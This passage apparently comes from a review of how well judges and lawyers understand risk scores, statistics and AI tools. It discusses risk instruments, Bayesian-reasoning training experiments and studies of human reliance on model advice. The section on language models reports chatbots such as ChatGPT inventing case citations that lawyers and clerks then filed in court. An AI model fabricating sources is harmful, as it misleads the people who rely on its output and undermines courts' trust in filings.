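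Judges also have limited opportunities to use the training. The judges reported forensic evidence in about 37% of their past cases and hearings on admissibility in about 15%. Even at a hearing, a judge may recognise a weakness and admit the evidence anyway. In interviews for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* (2022), judges said that under current standards an expert should not give an opinion without disclosing the data behind it, but acknowledged that many judges admit such opinions, citing precedent and outside pressure. One thought that some colleagues simply do not like to exclude evidence.

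### Familiarity with a risk score

Virginia introduced a risk assessment instrument for sentencing in 2003. In a survey of the state's judges that John Monahan, Anne Metz and Brandon Garrett published in 2018, only 29% described themselves as "very familiar" with the instrument. This figure is based on the judges' own assessment of their knowledge, and it does not distinguish between kinds of knowledge.

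Even a judge who uses a score regularly may not know what it is made of. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (2018), by Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, estimates that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS violence score. A judge who would normally consider a young defendant less to blame may see only the words "high risk of violence", read them as a judgment of his character and increase the sentence, even though the label mostly reflects his age. Stevenson and Slobogin did not test what judges knew about the score. They propose a modest remedy, which is for the COMPAS report to state plainly how much age contributes, so that judges would not have to learn the formula.

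Judges may correct for how a tool treats youth without being told how much weight it gives it. Virginia's instrument would have lengthened young defendants' sentences if judges had followed it, according to earlier research summarized in *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023). In practice, the judges were more lenient towards young people than the instrument advised. They presumably relied on their ordinary views about youth, from which they could work out which way to adjust but not by how much.

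### An instrument that judges ignored

Pruss's own study makes it possible to separate ignorance of a tool from other reasons for not using it. Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. The tool assigns 0 to 18 points for age, gender, criminal record and current offense, and sorts people into low, typical and high risk of a new conviction within three years. Judges never see the points or the category. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form displays "Additional Information", which suggests ordering a pre-sentence investigation, a report on the defendant's background. If the risk is typical, the form displays "NA".

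Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Only two said they consulted the instrument regularly, and neither could remember a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. The Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission, which built the instrument, found in its own data that judges were ordering reports no more often than before.

All but two of the judges had some misconception about the tool, such as believing that it showed them a score or covered drunk-driving cases. Several asked Pruss to point out where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The Commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but its staff said that the pandemic derailed it. Ordinary judicial education also had problems. One judge told Pruss that an online training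 session was running in the background while they talked.

Only one of the four judges who were well-informed supporters of risk assessment consulted the instrument regularly, which weakens the apparently strong case for a course in use knowledge. Like the other judges, they had reasons for not using it that had more to do with their work than with what they knew. The table lists the main reasons, with an assessment of what teaching could do about each.

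| Reason for ignoring the instrument | Could a course help? |
|---|---|
| The judge did not know it existed or where to find the result | Yes, with a few minutes of use knowledge |
| The judge had a fixed habit of ordering reports in every trial case, only in serious cases or almost never | Only if it gave the judge a reason to change |
| The county's reports contained little that the judge could not learn by talking to the defendant | No, the county would have to improve the reports |
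| A report can take 60 days or more, which a low-risk defendant might spend in jail | No, this is a sound reason to hesitate |
| The judge thought a formula missed the person's circumstances | Perhaps, if it compared judges' predictions with the tool's |
| The judge trusted experience more | Perhaps, for the same reason |

Literacy cannot remove a difficulty created by the tool's design. The phrase "Additional Information" means either that the defendant is unusually likely to be convicted again or that he is unusually unlikely to be. One judge worried that colleagues would read it as a sign of danger. A course could warn them about this, but a judge who has only the phrase still cannot tell which meaning applies. An earlier version showed the score and a chart of the risk distribution, but the Commission removed both after years of public criticism. Over half of the judges told Pruss they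 would have preferred different information, and one demand was "Show me the math".

Pruss's sample is small, since 17% of the 86 judges she approached agreed to talk. It probably overrepresents judges interested in risk assessment, which makes the lack of use more striking. She discloses in the paper that she has campaigned against such technology, but the Commission's figures are consistent with her interviews.

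### What scores do to decisions

Pennsylvania's tool only suggested a report, and stronger interventions have had more effect, at least for a while. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) covers more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased a little. Stevenson did not measure what judges knew, so the study can't show whether they forgot what they had learned, disagreed with the scores or responded to other pressures. Because the changes faded, a study of a course for judges could overstate its lasting effect if the follow-up period is short.

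Studies of Kentucky also conflict on racial disparities. Stevenson found no effect on disparities in detention once she allowed for trends that differed by region. Pruss cites another study, which found that disparities grew because judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Teaching judges how the score works would not necessarily address this, since they were applying the same score differently to Black and white defendants.

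Some judges use scores selectively to protect themselves. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), a study of pretrial hearings in four courts, describes judges who relied on a score when it helped them process or justify a decision and otherwise set it aside. A judge who fears blame if a released defendant commits a serious crime can cite a low score as evidence that the release was reasonable. Even a judge who knows very well how to evaluate these tools can respond to that incentive.

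In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They reviewed selected studies, mostly American, and did not attempt an exhaustive search. Their largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which the odds of incarceration with a tool were 0.63 times the odds without it. They describe the reduction as small, but if half of defendants would otherwise be incarcerated, it would lower the share to about 39%. The quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution, because more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias.

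Clearer evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, in which researchers gave judges PSA reports in some of 1,891 cases and withheld them in the rest. Judges who saw a report made decisions that matched its recommendation about 70% of the time, though they would often have reached the same decision without it. Measured by new offenses, the judges' rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial therefore found no sign that the reports improved or worsened decisions, although it could have missed a small effect.

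Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the instrument's influence declined over the years. Course lessons about automation bias therefore prepare judges for a problem that seems uncommon with these tools, and they might encourage judges to reject good advice as well as bad.

One study in the review found that some of its 62 judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges whose overrides made matters worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful judges seem to have known which of it was useful. With so few judges, the comparison is only suggestive.

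### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania made it possible to test whether people can recognise a bad score. In Allegheny County, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A tool uses administrative records to give them a score for the risk to the child. For a time, the fault caused errors in some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared these scores with the ones the tool should have produced.

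The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is evidence that they relied on the tool appropriately rather than becoming wary of every score. They missed some errors, and the study did not test what they knew about the tool.

The most likely explanation is that they knew more about the family. A worker hears the allegation from the caller and can look through the records. If the caller describes an injured toddler and the file lists several earlier investigations, a very low score will look odd even to someone who doesn't know how the model weighs its inputs. Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed workers at a child-welfare agency for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) and found that the workers' reliance on the score depended partly on contextual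 information the model lacked and partly on their beliefs about its limits. According to a related study of call screeners in Pennsylvania, which Pruss quotes, the screeners reduced a racial disparity in the algorithm's recommendations by "making holistic risk assessments and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations".

So the knowledge that helped was largely expertise in child welfare and some knowledge of what the score covered. Mathematical knowledge seems to have been unnecessary. It is less clear that judges could do the same, because much of what a judge knows about a defendant at a bail hearing comes from the same records as the score. Knowledge of a case also helps only with errors that make that case look strange, and not with a reversal like the one in Pennington County.

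### Language models in chambers and in court filings

Judges who pay little attention to risk scores may still use chatbots. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44% of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal professionals in 96 countries said they had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. The sample combines many countries and professions, so these figures do not describe the judges of any particular court system, and use has almost certainly grown since. Sawicki (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that American court systems had become enthusiastic about generative AI while training remained "scattershot".

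Fabricated citations are the best-known result of using these tools carelessly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT, and the judge fined them $5,000. One of them said he had not realised that the program could make up cases. That is basic knowledge for anyone using the tool, and a short warning might have stopped him.

That excuse soon became hard to believe. The case made headlines around the world, many courts issued orders about AI, and in July 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to understand the limits of these tools and check their output. Fabricated citations kept appearing. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner at a large firm in Alabama added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, although his firm had warned its lawyers about the risk and had a policy on AI use. The judge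 disqualified three lawyers from the case and said that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not deterring people.

In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors produced by AI. They told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Neals said his chambers already prohibited such use.

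All these cases called for one of the simplest skills in AI literacy, looking up every case before citing it. Any lawyer can do that, and lawyers had a professional duty to do it long before language models existed. The people in the later cases mostly needed time, supervision or a habit of checking, and explaining further how language models work would probably have added little. But a warning in an email is a weak form of teaching, so these cases are better evidence against relying on warnings than against courses in which lawyers practise checking a draft that contains invented cases.

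It is tempting to settle the matter by counting. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with fabricated AI material, and by late 2025 it had several hundred entries. The growing total could mean that warnings and training have failed, but it is also what one would expect if they had worked and many more people had started using AI. What matters is a rate:

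rate of fabrication = filings with fabricated citations / all filings prepared with AI

Suppose lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year and 1% of them, or 100, contain an invented case. If training then halves the rate to 0.5% while use grows to 100,000 filings, the number of such filings rises to 500. Someone who saw only the counts would conclude that the problem had become five times worse after the training.

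The numerator is uncertain too. It includes only fabrications that an opponent or judge noticed and a court then wrote about, so it would rise if courts checked more closely, even if lawyers' behavior stayed the same. Many entries in the database concern people who represented themselves and would never have attended a course for lawyers.

A bar association could obtain a proper rate by randomly assigning lawyers to take a course early or late. It would then need to draw a random sample of filings from both groups, find out which ones the lawyers had prepared with AI, and look up every citation in those filings. Repeating the check a year later would show whether the lawyers who took the course early were still looking up their cases.

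## Experiments in teaching statistics and scientific method to legal professionals

Surveys measure only what judges already know. To find out what judges could learn, researchers have to teach people trained in law, or compare people who have had such teaching with people who have not.

### What law school leaves out

Law school does little to improve statistical reasoning, judging by the best-known comparison. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They compared first-year and third-year students in each field, then retested many of the first-years two years later, including 77 law students, to see how each person's scores had changed.

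Some questions were about statistics, such as why the leading batting average after two weeks of a baseball season is always higher than anyone's average at the end. A very high early average is partly luck. Other questions were about research methods. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by announcing that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. The strongest evidence against this defense is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. A judge needs the same reasoning when a county credits a risk assessment instrument with a fall in missed hearings.

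Psychology and medical students improved substantially on these questions in both comparisons, while law and chemistry students made no significant gain in either. The law students did get better at working out what an inspector must check to enforce a rule of the form "if a passenger enters the country, he must have been vaccinated". Lehman and colleagues think each field improved the reasoning it practised. Law students spend a lot of time on permissions and obligations, while medical students hear constantly about uncertain diagnoses and false positives.

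The students chose their own subjects instead of being randomly assigned, so those who picked psychology may have liked data and improved anyway. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The retested students in the four fields had started with similar scores on the statistical and methodological questions. Practice does not explain the gains either, because separate groups who took the test twice within about six weeks did no better the second time. But the researchers could not tell which part of a two-year program had produced the gains.

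In a partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, psychology students in social, clinical and similar branches averaged 40.5% on the statistical and methodological questions in their first year and 64.2% in their third. Students in the natural-science branches, such as physiological psychology, did not improve, although they too had learned the rules formally. Lehman and colleagues suspect that this was because they had less practice in applying the rules to everyday events. The result is a reason to include such practice in a course for judges, but with only 17 students in the natural-science groups, it does not prove that practice made the difference.

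The study did not include a special statistics course for the law students. Their flat scores are evidence about the curriculum at one law school in the 1980s and do not show that law students cannot learn the material.

### Counting defendants

Whole numbers made it easy to see the answer to the falling-barrel problem that many magistrate judges got wrong. Psychologists call these numbers natural frequencies. They are counts of cases from a single group, sorted by what is true of each case and the result the test or tool gave.

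A hypothetical tool flags defendants as likely to be rearrested. Of 1,000 defendants, 100 will be rearrested, and the tool flags 60 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 who will not be rearrested.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not rearrested | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| **Total** | **240** | **760** | **1,000** |

The tool flags 240 people and police rearrest 60 of them, so its positive predictive value is 25%. A flagged defendant will probably not be rearrested. Police also rearrest 40 of the 760 people without a flag, or about 5%.

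A developer would more likely describe the same tool in percentages. The base rate is 10%, the tool flags 60% of people who will be rearrested (its true-positive rate), and it has a false-positive rate of 20%. To get from these figures to the positive predictive value, a judge needs Bayes' formula. Write R for "rearrested" and F for "flagged", and read P(R | F) as the probability that a person is rearrested, given a flag:

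P(R | F) = P(R) × P(F | R) / [P(R) × P(F | R) + P(not R) × P(F | not R)]

P(R | F) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

The numerator, 0.06, is the 60 flagged people who were rearrested, divided by 1,000, and the denominator, 0.24, is all 240 flagged people, divided by 1,000. The formula uses the same information as the table but replaces the counting with one line of arithmetic.

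The rule for combining expert opinions gives the same result. People who will be rearrested are three times as likely to be flagged as people who will not (60% versus 20%), so a flag triples the odds of rearrest, from 1:9 to 1:3.

Whole numbers help only if they preserve the relative sizes of the groups. Suppose a report states that the tool flags 60 in every 100 people who will be rearrested and 20 in every 100 who will not, but omits that the second group is nine times as large as the first. A reader who adds the figures would wrongly conclude that 60 of 80 flagged people, or 75%, will be rearrested. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, stress that frequencies standardised in this way do not make the reasoning easier, because they leave out the base rate.

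### A format that helps without teaching

Lindsey and colleagues tested natural frequencies on 127 advanced law students and 27 professional jurists in Germany. Each participant read the files of two realistic rape cases in which the defendant's DNA matched a trace from the crime scene. In one file the expert gave the statistics as probabilities, and in the other as natural frequencies. The researchers varied which case and which format came first.

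As many as 10 million men fitted the attacker's description. In the probability version, the chance that a randomly selected person had the DNA profile was 0.0001%, and the chance that the analysis would show a match for someone without the profile was 0.001%. In the frequency version, about 10 of the 10 million men had the profile, and the analysis would also show a match for about 100 of the others.

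The second version requires only a short calculation. The analysis would report a match for about 110 men, of whom 10 really have the profile, so the probability that a matching man has the profile is about 9%. If no other evidence distinguishes him from the other matching men, the probability that he is the source of the trace is 1 in 110, or just under 1%.

Between 40% and 50% of the students and between 70% and 75% of the jurists answered correctly when given frequencies, but only one student and a few jurists did when given probabilities. The most common mistake was to subtract the rarity of the profile, or the laboratory's error rate, from 100%, which gives an answer like 99.999%. A bonus for correct answers made no difference.

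The format also affected verdicts, with participants returning between one and a half times and twice as many guilty verdicts when they had read probabilities. Whether a witness had identified the defendant or the police had found him by searching a DNA database made no significant difference. The experiment cannot show which verdicts were correct, but people who treat a match as nearly certain proof are probably convicting too readily when the statistics alone put the chance that it identifies the right person below 1%.

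D. H. Kaye, the journal's editor, pointed out in the same issue that the frequency version replaced percentages with whole numbers and also told participants how many men would match correctly and how many by mistake, so they only had to divide. The probability group did not get this help, so it was unclear how much of the improvement would remain if an expert only restated the same percentages in the form "1 in a million".

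Participants did not learn a method from natural frequencies that they could apply to probabilities. About half of them read a file with natural frequencies first and then, almost immediately, one with mathematically identical probabilities. Those who had found the right answer in the first file could not find it in the second. A court that wants judges to understand one statistic can therefore ask the expert to present it well, but should not expect this to help them understand the next expert's percentages.

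Another reason not to rely on presentation alone is that somebody has to choose it. Lindsey and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Koehler in which mock jurors read that a suspect had a 0.1% chance of matching if he was not the source of some blood. Most were 99% certain that he was the source. Others read the same statistic worded differently: one in a thousand people in Houston who were not the source would also match. More than a third of these jurors were equally certain that he was *not* the source. A prosecutor and a defense lawyer will each prefer the wording that helps their case, and a juror who cannot convert one into the other can be swayed by whoever speaks last. *Statistics in the Jury Box*, which reviews earlier studies of DNA evidence, found that mock jurors, students and jurists all tended to misjudge match statistics by the standard of probability theory.

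### Teaching people to make the conversion

In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer (2001) used a computer tutorial to teach university students to reason about probabilities. One version taught students to convert percentages into counts (natural frequencies) themselves, and another taught them to put the probabilities into Bayes' formula. Both groups could apply what they learned to new problems, but the students who learned to convert to counts improved more at first and kept more of the improvement when the researchers retested them weeks later.

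A smaller classroom experiment found a similar difference in how long the learning lasted. Ruscio (2003), in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, taught 113 students to solve a problem about mammograms with the formula, a two-by-two table like the one above, or one of two other frequency diagrams. All the groups did equally well on new problems immediately after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the formula solved fewer than the other groups. A test at the end of a judicial course could easily miss a difference that appears only weeks later.

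Neither experiment was designed for lawyers. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger randomised trial with 255 law students and 260 medical students in Germany. The researchers assigned each student to one of four computer courses, which took 32 minutes on average, or to no course. Everyone took a test beforehand, another the same day and a third about eight weeks later. A payment of about $75 helped ensure that all 515 students completed all three tests, so drop-outs cannot have distorted the results.

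Two of the courses combined natural frequencies with a drawing. The more successful one was a "double tree". For the invented tool, a student would write 1,000 at the top and branch down to the 100 people who will be rearrested and the 900 who will not. The 100 then branch into 60 and 40, and the 900 into 180 and 720. The lines rejoin into 240 flagged and 760 not flagged, and finally into 1,000 at the bottom. The answer is one of the four middle numbers divided by the number below it. The other drawing was a square divided into areas proportional to the groups. A third course taught natural frequencies without a drawing, and a fourth taught the probability tree used in German schools, with percentages on the branches.

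The tests gave only percentages, so students had to make the conversion themselves. An answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point of the right one. The table shows the estimated share of problems that students with average school mathematics solved.

| Course | Before | Same day | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with natural frequencies | 15% | 72% | 57% |
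| Natural frequencies only | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

The untaught students also improved, presumably from practice, so the fair measure of a course is how far its students outperformed them. Over eight weeks, this lead shrank from 30 percentage points to 9 for natural frequencies alone, and from 46 to 32 for the double tree. A 32-point lead is still a large effect for half an hour's teaching.

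The results complicate the case for natural frequencies. The school method, which used no frequencies, did about as well as frequencies without a drawing, and the square did no better than either. Steib and colleagues note that earlier comparisons between frequency diagrams and probability training found anything from large differences to none. Combining frequencies with one particular diagram, which students could sketch on paper when they met a new problem, worked best.

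Law students did clearly worse than medical students on all three tests. The researchers attribute much of this gap to mathematics, since the law students had averaged 9.7 out of 15 in their final school grade and the medical students 12.7. The courses seem to have worked similarly in both groups, but the table combines their scores, and the law students' scores alone would have been lower. The double tree was the only course that suited weak and strong mathematicians equally well, which makes it a sensible choice for a profession that attracts few science graduates. Judges who left school decades ago may need longer to learn it than students in their early twenties.

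Several problems were about software. One concerned a facial recognition system that looks for banned football fans in a crowd where 0.5% of people are banned. It raises the alarm for 80% of banned fans and 1% of everyone else, so only about 29% of its alarms are correct. In another, about COMPAS, the base rate was 42%, the true-positive rate 70% and the false-positive rate 10%, so about 84% of positive results are correct. The tests also included a problem from the other profession, such as a pregnancy test for the law students, and students did about as well on it as on problems from their own field. The skill therefore transferred to new subjects, provided that the problem included the same three numbers.

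### Noticing that a study is flawed

A judge who calculates correctly with those three numbers will still get a wrong answer if the error rate is wrong. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested whether judges could tell sound research from unsound. The judges read descriptions of an expert's study, which varied in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study and whether it was well designed.

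One flawed version contained a confound, something other than the supposed cause that also differed between the groups. For example, if a court introduced a risk score and text-message reminders in the same month, it could not simply credit the score with better attendance, because the reminders might have caused it. Other versions lacked a control group or were designed so that the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results.

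About 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence. Neither the quality of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal made a difference to that share, although peer review is one of the factors in *Daubert*. Judges with scientific training were somewhat better at evaluating the research itself. They rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded one lower. But they were no better at marking down the study without a control group or the one open to experimenter bias.

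This is some evidence against Brewer's view that nonexperts can choose only arbitrarily, because judges with a modest amount of training judged one common flaw better. It is weaker evidence that a course would help, because the judges had trained before the experiment, and those who sought out training may already have been more interested in science. Their better ratings also did not lead to different rulings overall. Judges can have legal reasons for excluding a sound study, such as doubts about its relevance, but they should still have admitted the flawed studies less often.

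Later experiments with similar designs are not much more encouraging. In 2009 Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave adults who were eligible for jury service a simulated trial involving a study that was either sound or had one of the same three kinds of flaw. Participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the other two. Jacqueline Chorn and Kovera (2019) found that varying the reliability and validity of psychological evidence did not influence the decisions of judges, attorneys or mock jurors.

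Jurors may also assume that a judge has already checked the expert evidence they hear. In *The Gatekeeper Effect*, mock jurors were less critical of expert evidence, and more persuaded by it, when it appeared in a trial than when they read it outside a courtroom context. Telling them that a judge had reviewed the evidence made no difference, which suggests that they already assumed this. If so, a judge who admits a weak validation study because the jury can weigh it may make jurors less critical of the study.

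### From one statistic to a whole model

The skills in these experiments are the core of evaluation knowledge, but judges rarely face the same problem with a risk assessment instrument as with a DNA match. Researchers validating the PSA can count how many people with each score came to court, as in the New Mexico study. This gives judges the figure they want without a formula. For a tool with good local data, a clear table in each report might therefore help more than a course in Bayesian reasoning.

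The calculation is useful when a developer publishes only error rates, or when the base rate changes. Suppose a judge uses the invented tool in a county where 300 of every 1,000 defendants are rearrested. If the tool still flags 60% of them and 20% of the others, it will flag 180 people correctly and 140 wrongly, and the positive predictive value will rise from 25% to 56%. A judge who had learned to draw a double tree could work this out in a minute or two.

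The calculation is only reliable if the error rates apply locally, and rates measured in one place may not hold elsewhere. In Pennington County, where the failure-to-appear score worked in reverse for Native American defendants, a judge who combined the local base rate with error rates from another state would have reached a precise but misleading answer for most of the people in the study. More practice with the formula would not have revealed the mistake. To suspect it, she would have to ask who was in the validation sample, which is closer to what Lehman and colleagues and Kovera and McAuliff tested than to the content of a 32-minute course on probability.

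A course for courts would therefore have to teach both the calculation and how to question a study. The evidence that teaching works is much better for the calculation, which people trained in law can learn quickly and partly retain for at least two months. Learning to question a study seems to take longer. The medical and psychology students who improved at it had spent two years in fields where such questions come up constantly, and even judges with scientific training missed some of the flaws.

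A judge who correctly works out that a flagged defendant has a 25% chance of rearrest must still decide whether that justifies supervision or detention, and two well-taught judges could disagree. Steib and colleagues measured whether students found the right number, but not whether they made better decisions with it. Lindsey and colleagues recorded verdicts but could not know which were right.

Natural frequencies are hardest to apply to language models, because these models have no single false-positive rate. A model that summarises short motions accurately may make many mistakes with long trial transcripts, and its error rate can change when the company updates it or a lawyer words the request differently. Natural frequencies still help with a narrow, repeated task. If a court checked 1,000 summaries of bail motions and found that 30 left out a relevant conviction, a judge would know roughly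 what to expect from the next one, but she would need a new count for sentencing reports.

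## Experiments on machine-learning knowledge and reliance on a model's advice

A judge who can calculate a positive predictive value may still follow a bad recommendation. Researchers who study how people use computers test this by giving people a task, showing them a model's advice, making sure some of it is wrong, and counting how often people follow it. Very few participants have been judges, and the tasks, such as identifying animals or spotting fake hotel reviews, are very different from a bail hearing. But the researchers know the right answer to every question, whereas nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released.

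### Do people who know more reject more wrong advice?

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) compared 175 adults with very different amounts of technical knowledge, recruited through email lists, Reddit and Facebook. More than four in five had a university degree. Participants first took a multiple-choice test with 3 questions on logic, 8 on mathematics and 11 on machine learning. The easier questions covered topics like the variance of a sample, and the harder ones covered specialist techniques. The test therefore measured mostly mathematical knowledge, with a little evaluation knowledge. A question about false positives and false negatives was among the five hardest, and fewer than 28% of participants got it right.

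Participants then answered 32 questions about images. One task was to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and the other was to say which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Participants had no help on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, they saw a recommendation from a real image-recognition model, in some cases with short videos about how it worked. The researchers picked the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong.

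| Share of questions answered correctly | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 59% | 72% |
| Correct advice | 91% | 90% |
| Wrong advice | 22% | 35% |

Wrong advice cut accuracy by about 36 percentage points in both tasks. Most people could judge the crowds correctly by themselves but gave up the right answer when the model's advice contradicted it.

The participants may have been less gullible than the figures suggest. The models' real accuracy on these tasks ranged from 72% to 93%. If a model is right 80% of the time and people respond to it as these participants did, they will answer 77% of the animal questions correctly with its advice, compared with 59% without it. People who struggle to tell a leopard from a jaguar therefore have good reason to follow such a model, but they need to notice when its advice is wrong. The participants were slightly able to do this, rejecting 29%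 of the wrong recommendations and 9.5% of the correct ones. They were also more likely to reject wrong advice when there was a visible reason for doubt, such as a blurred photograph.

To see whether knowledge improved this ability, Suresh and her colleagues sorted the participants by their test scores. Only 19 people did well in both mathematics and machine learning. When the advice was wrong, these 19 answered correctly more often than every other group except the one with strong mathematics and a middling score in machine learning. But they still followed wrong advice, and were less accurate with it than without it. With so few people, that drop was statistically significant only on the questions that required them to watch all the videos.

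Knowledge of mathematics seemed to matter at least as much as knowledge of machine learning. Among people with middling knowledge of machine learning, those who were stronger in mathematics coped better with wrong advice on the questions with compulsory videos. Among people with the same level of mathematics, those with low and middling knowledge of machine learning did not differ significantly. If the same is true of judges, teaching them mathematics may be more useful than teaching them how neural networks work.

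But the researchers measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything, so the top group's advantage is a correlation. People who can answer questions about regularization or transfer learning have usually spent years in technical education. They may also read more carefully or be more used to finding mistakes in a computer's output, and either could explain their results. The groups did equally well without advice, so the 19 were not simply better at recognising animals, but that does not rule out the other explanations. Even if knowledge was the cause, the advantage required far more of it than a judge could learn in a two-day course.

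People's ratings of their own expertise were a poor guide to what they knew. The 92 participants with the lowest scores in machine learning were spread almost evenly across the five self-rating levels, from "no knowledge" to "expert". About 18 of them rated themselves experts, nearly as many people as were in the whole top-scoring group. This is partly because the researchers deliberately recruited people with a range of self-ratings. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys like the one in Virginia, in which judges reported how familiar they were with the state's risk assessment instrument.

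### Overreliance and plain distrust

A study of teaching has to count the correct advice that people reject as well as the wrong advice that they follow. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, use a pair of measures that separates the two. Participants first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. If there are only two possible answers and the person disagrees with the model, one of them must be right. That leaves four outcomes:

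- A: the model was right and the person switched to its answer
- B: the model was right and the person did not switch
- C: the person was right and kept their answer
- D: the person was right and switched to the model's wrong answer

The measures are:

RAIR = A / (A + B)

RSR = C / (C + D)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of good advice that people accept when they need it. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of bad advice that they resist. Appropriate reliance requires both to be high.

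Suppose a group of trainees disagrees with a model in 100 cases, and the model is right in 60 of them. The table shows their results before a course and two ways the course could change them.

| | RAIR | RSR | Wrong advice followed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 42/60 = 70% | 16/40 = 40% | 24 | 58 |
| After, if they trust the model less | 30/60 = 50% | 28/40 = 70% | 12 | 58 |
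| After, if they tell good advice from bad | 42/60 = 70% | 28/40 = 70% | 12 | 70 |

In both versions, the course halves how much wrong advice trainees follow. Reporting only this figure would not distinguish the two versions, even though trainees' decisions in one of them are no better than before.

People who become warier of a model often reject its correct advice along with its wrong advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked online workers to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of a model. Some workers also saw a second opinion on each review, from another person or another model. These workers followed less of the first model's advice, both wrong and correct, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The second opinions often contradicted the model when it was right. In a further experiment, workers could choose whether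 to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed less of the model's wrong advice and no less of its correct advice, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with the model. None of these workers were taught about AI, but a course can make people warier in the same way.

### Tutorials for users

In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin randomly assigned members of the public to a tutorial or no tutorial before they did a task with a model's help. The tutorials differed in whether they were interactive and whether they covered machine learning in general or the particular model people were about to use. The tutorials taught people about using and evaluating models.

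An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced overreliance among participants who were good at the task, in cases where they could do better than the model. None of the tutorials changed how much participants who were poor at the task relied on the model. Lu and colleagues, including Yin, later described this as a general limitation of literacy lessons, which have been shown to work only for people with certain characteristics.

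The result makes sense if a lesson gives people a reason to doubt the model and their own skill helps them judge when to act on that doubt. The call screeners in Allegheny County had that kind of skill. If a judge cannot predict who will miss court any better than the tool can, a tutorial about the tool's weaknesses may make her doubt it without helping her judge when to act on her doubts.

Another approach is to improve that skill. Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan took this approach in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) with "model-driven tutorials", which teach people a task using patterns that a model has found. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Trainees read each review with the ten words that most influenced the model highlighted, in green if they suggested a genuine review and in red if they suggested a fake.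 They guessed, then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and a short explanation. Another version replaced the examples with a list of guidelines from scientific papers.

*Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022) reports an experiment in which online workers took a tutorial and then judged new reviews without any help. People did better after every type of tutorial than people with no training. The difference was statistically significant for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples, but not for examples that the researchers had selected by more elaborate methods. In another experiment, the workers also had the model's help. They trusted its correct predictions more than its wrong ones, but adding the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly change their overall trust in it.

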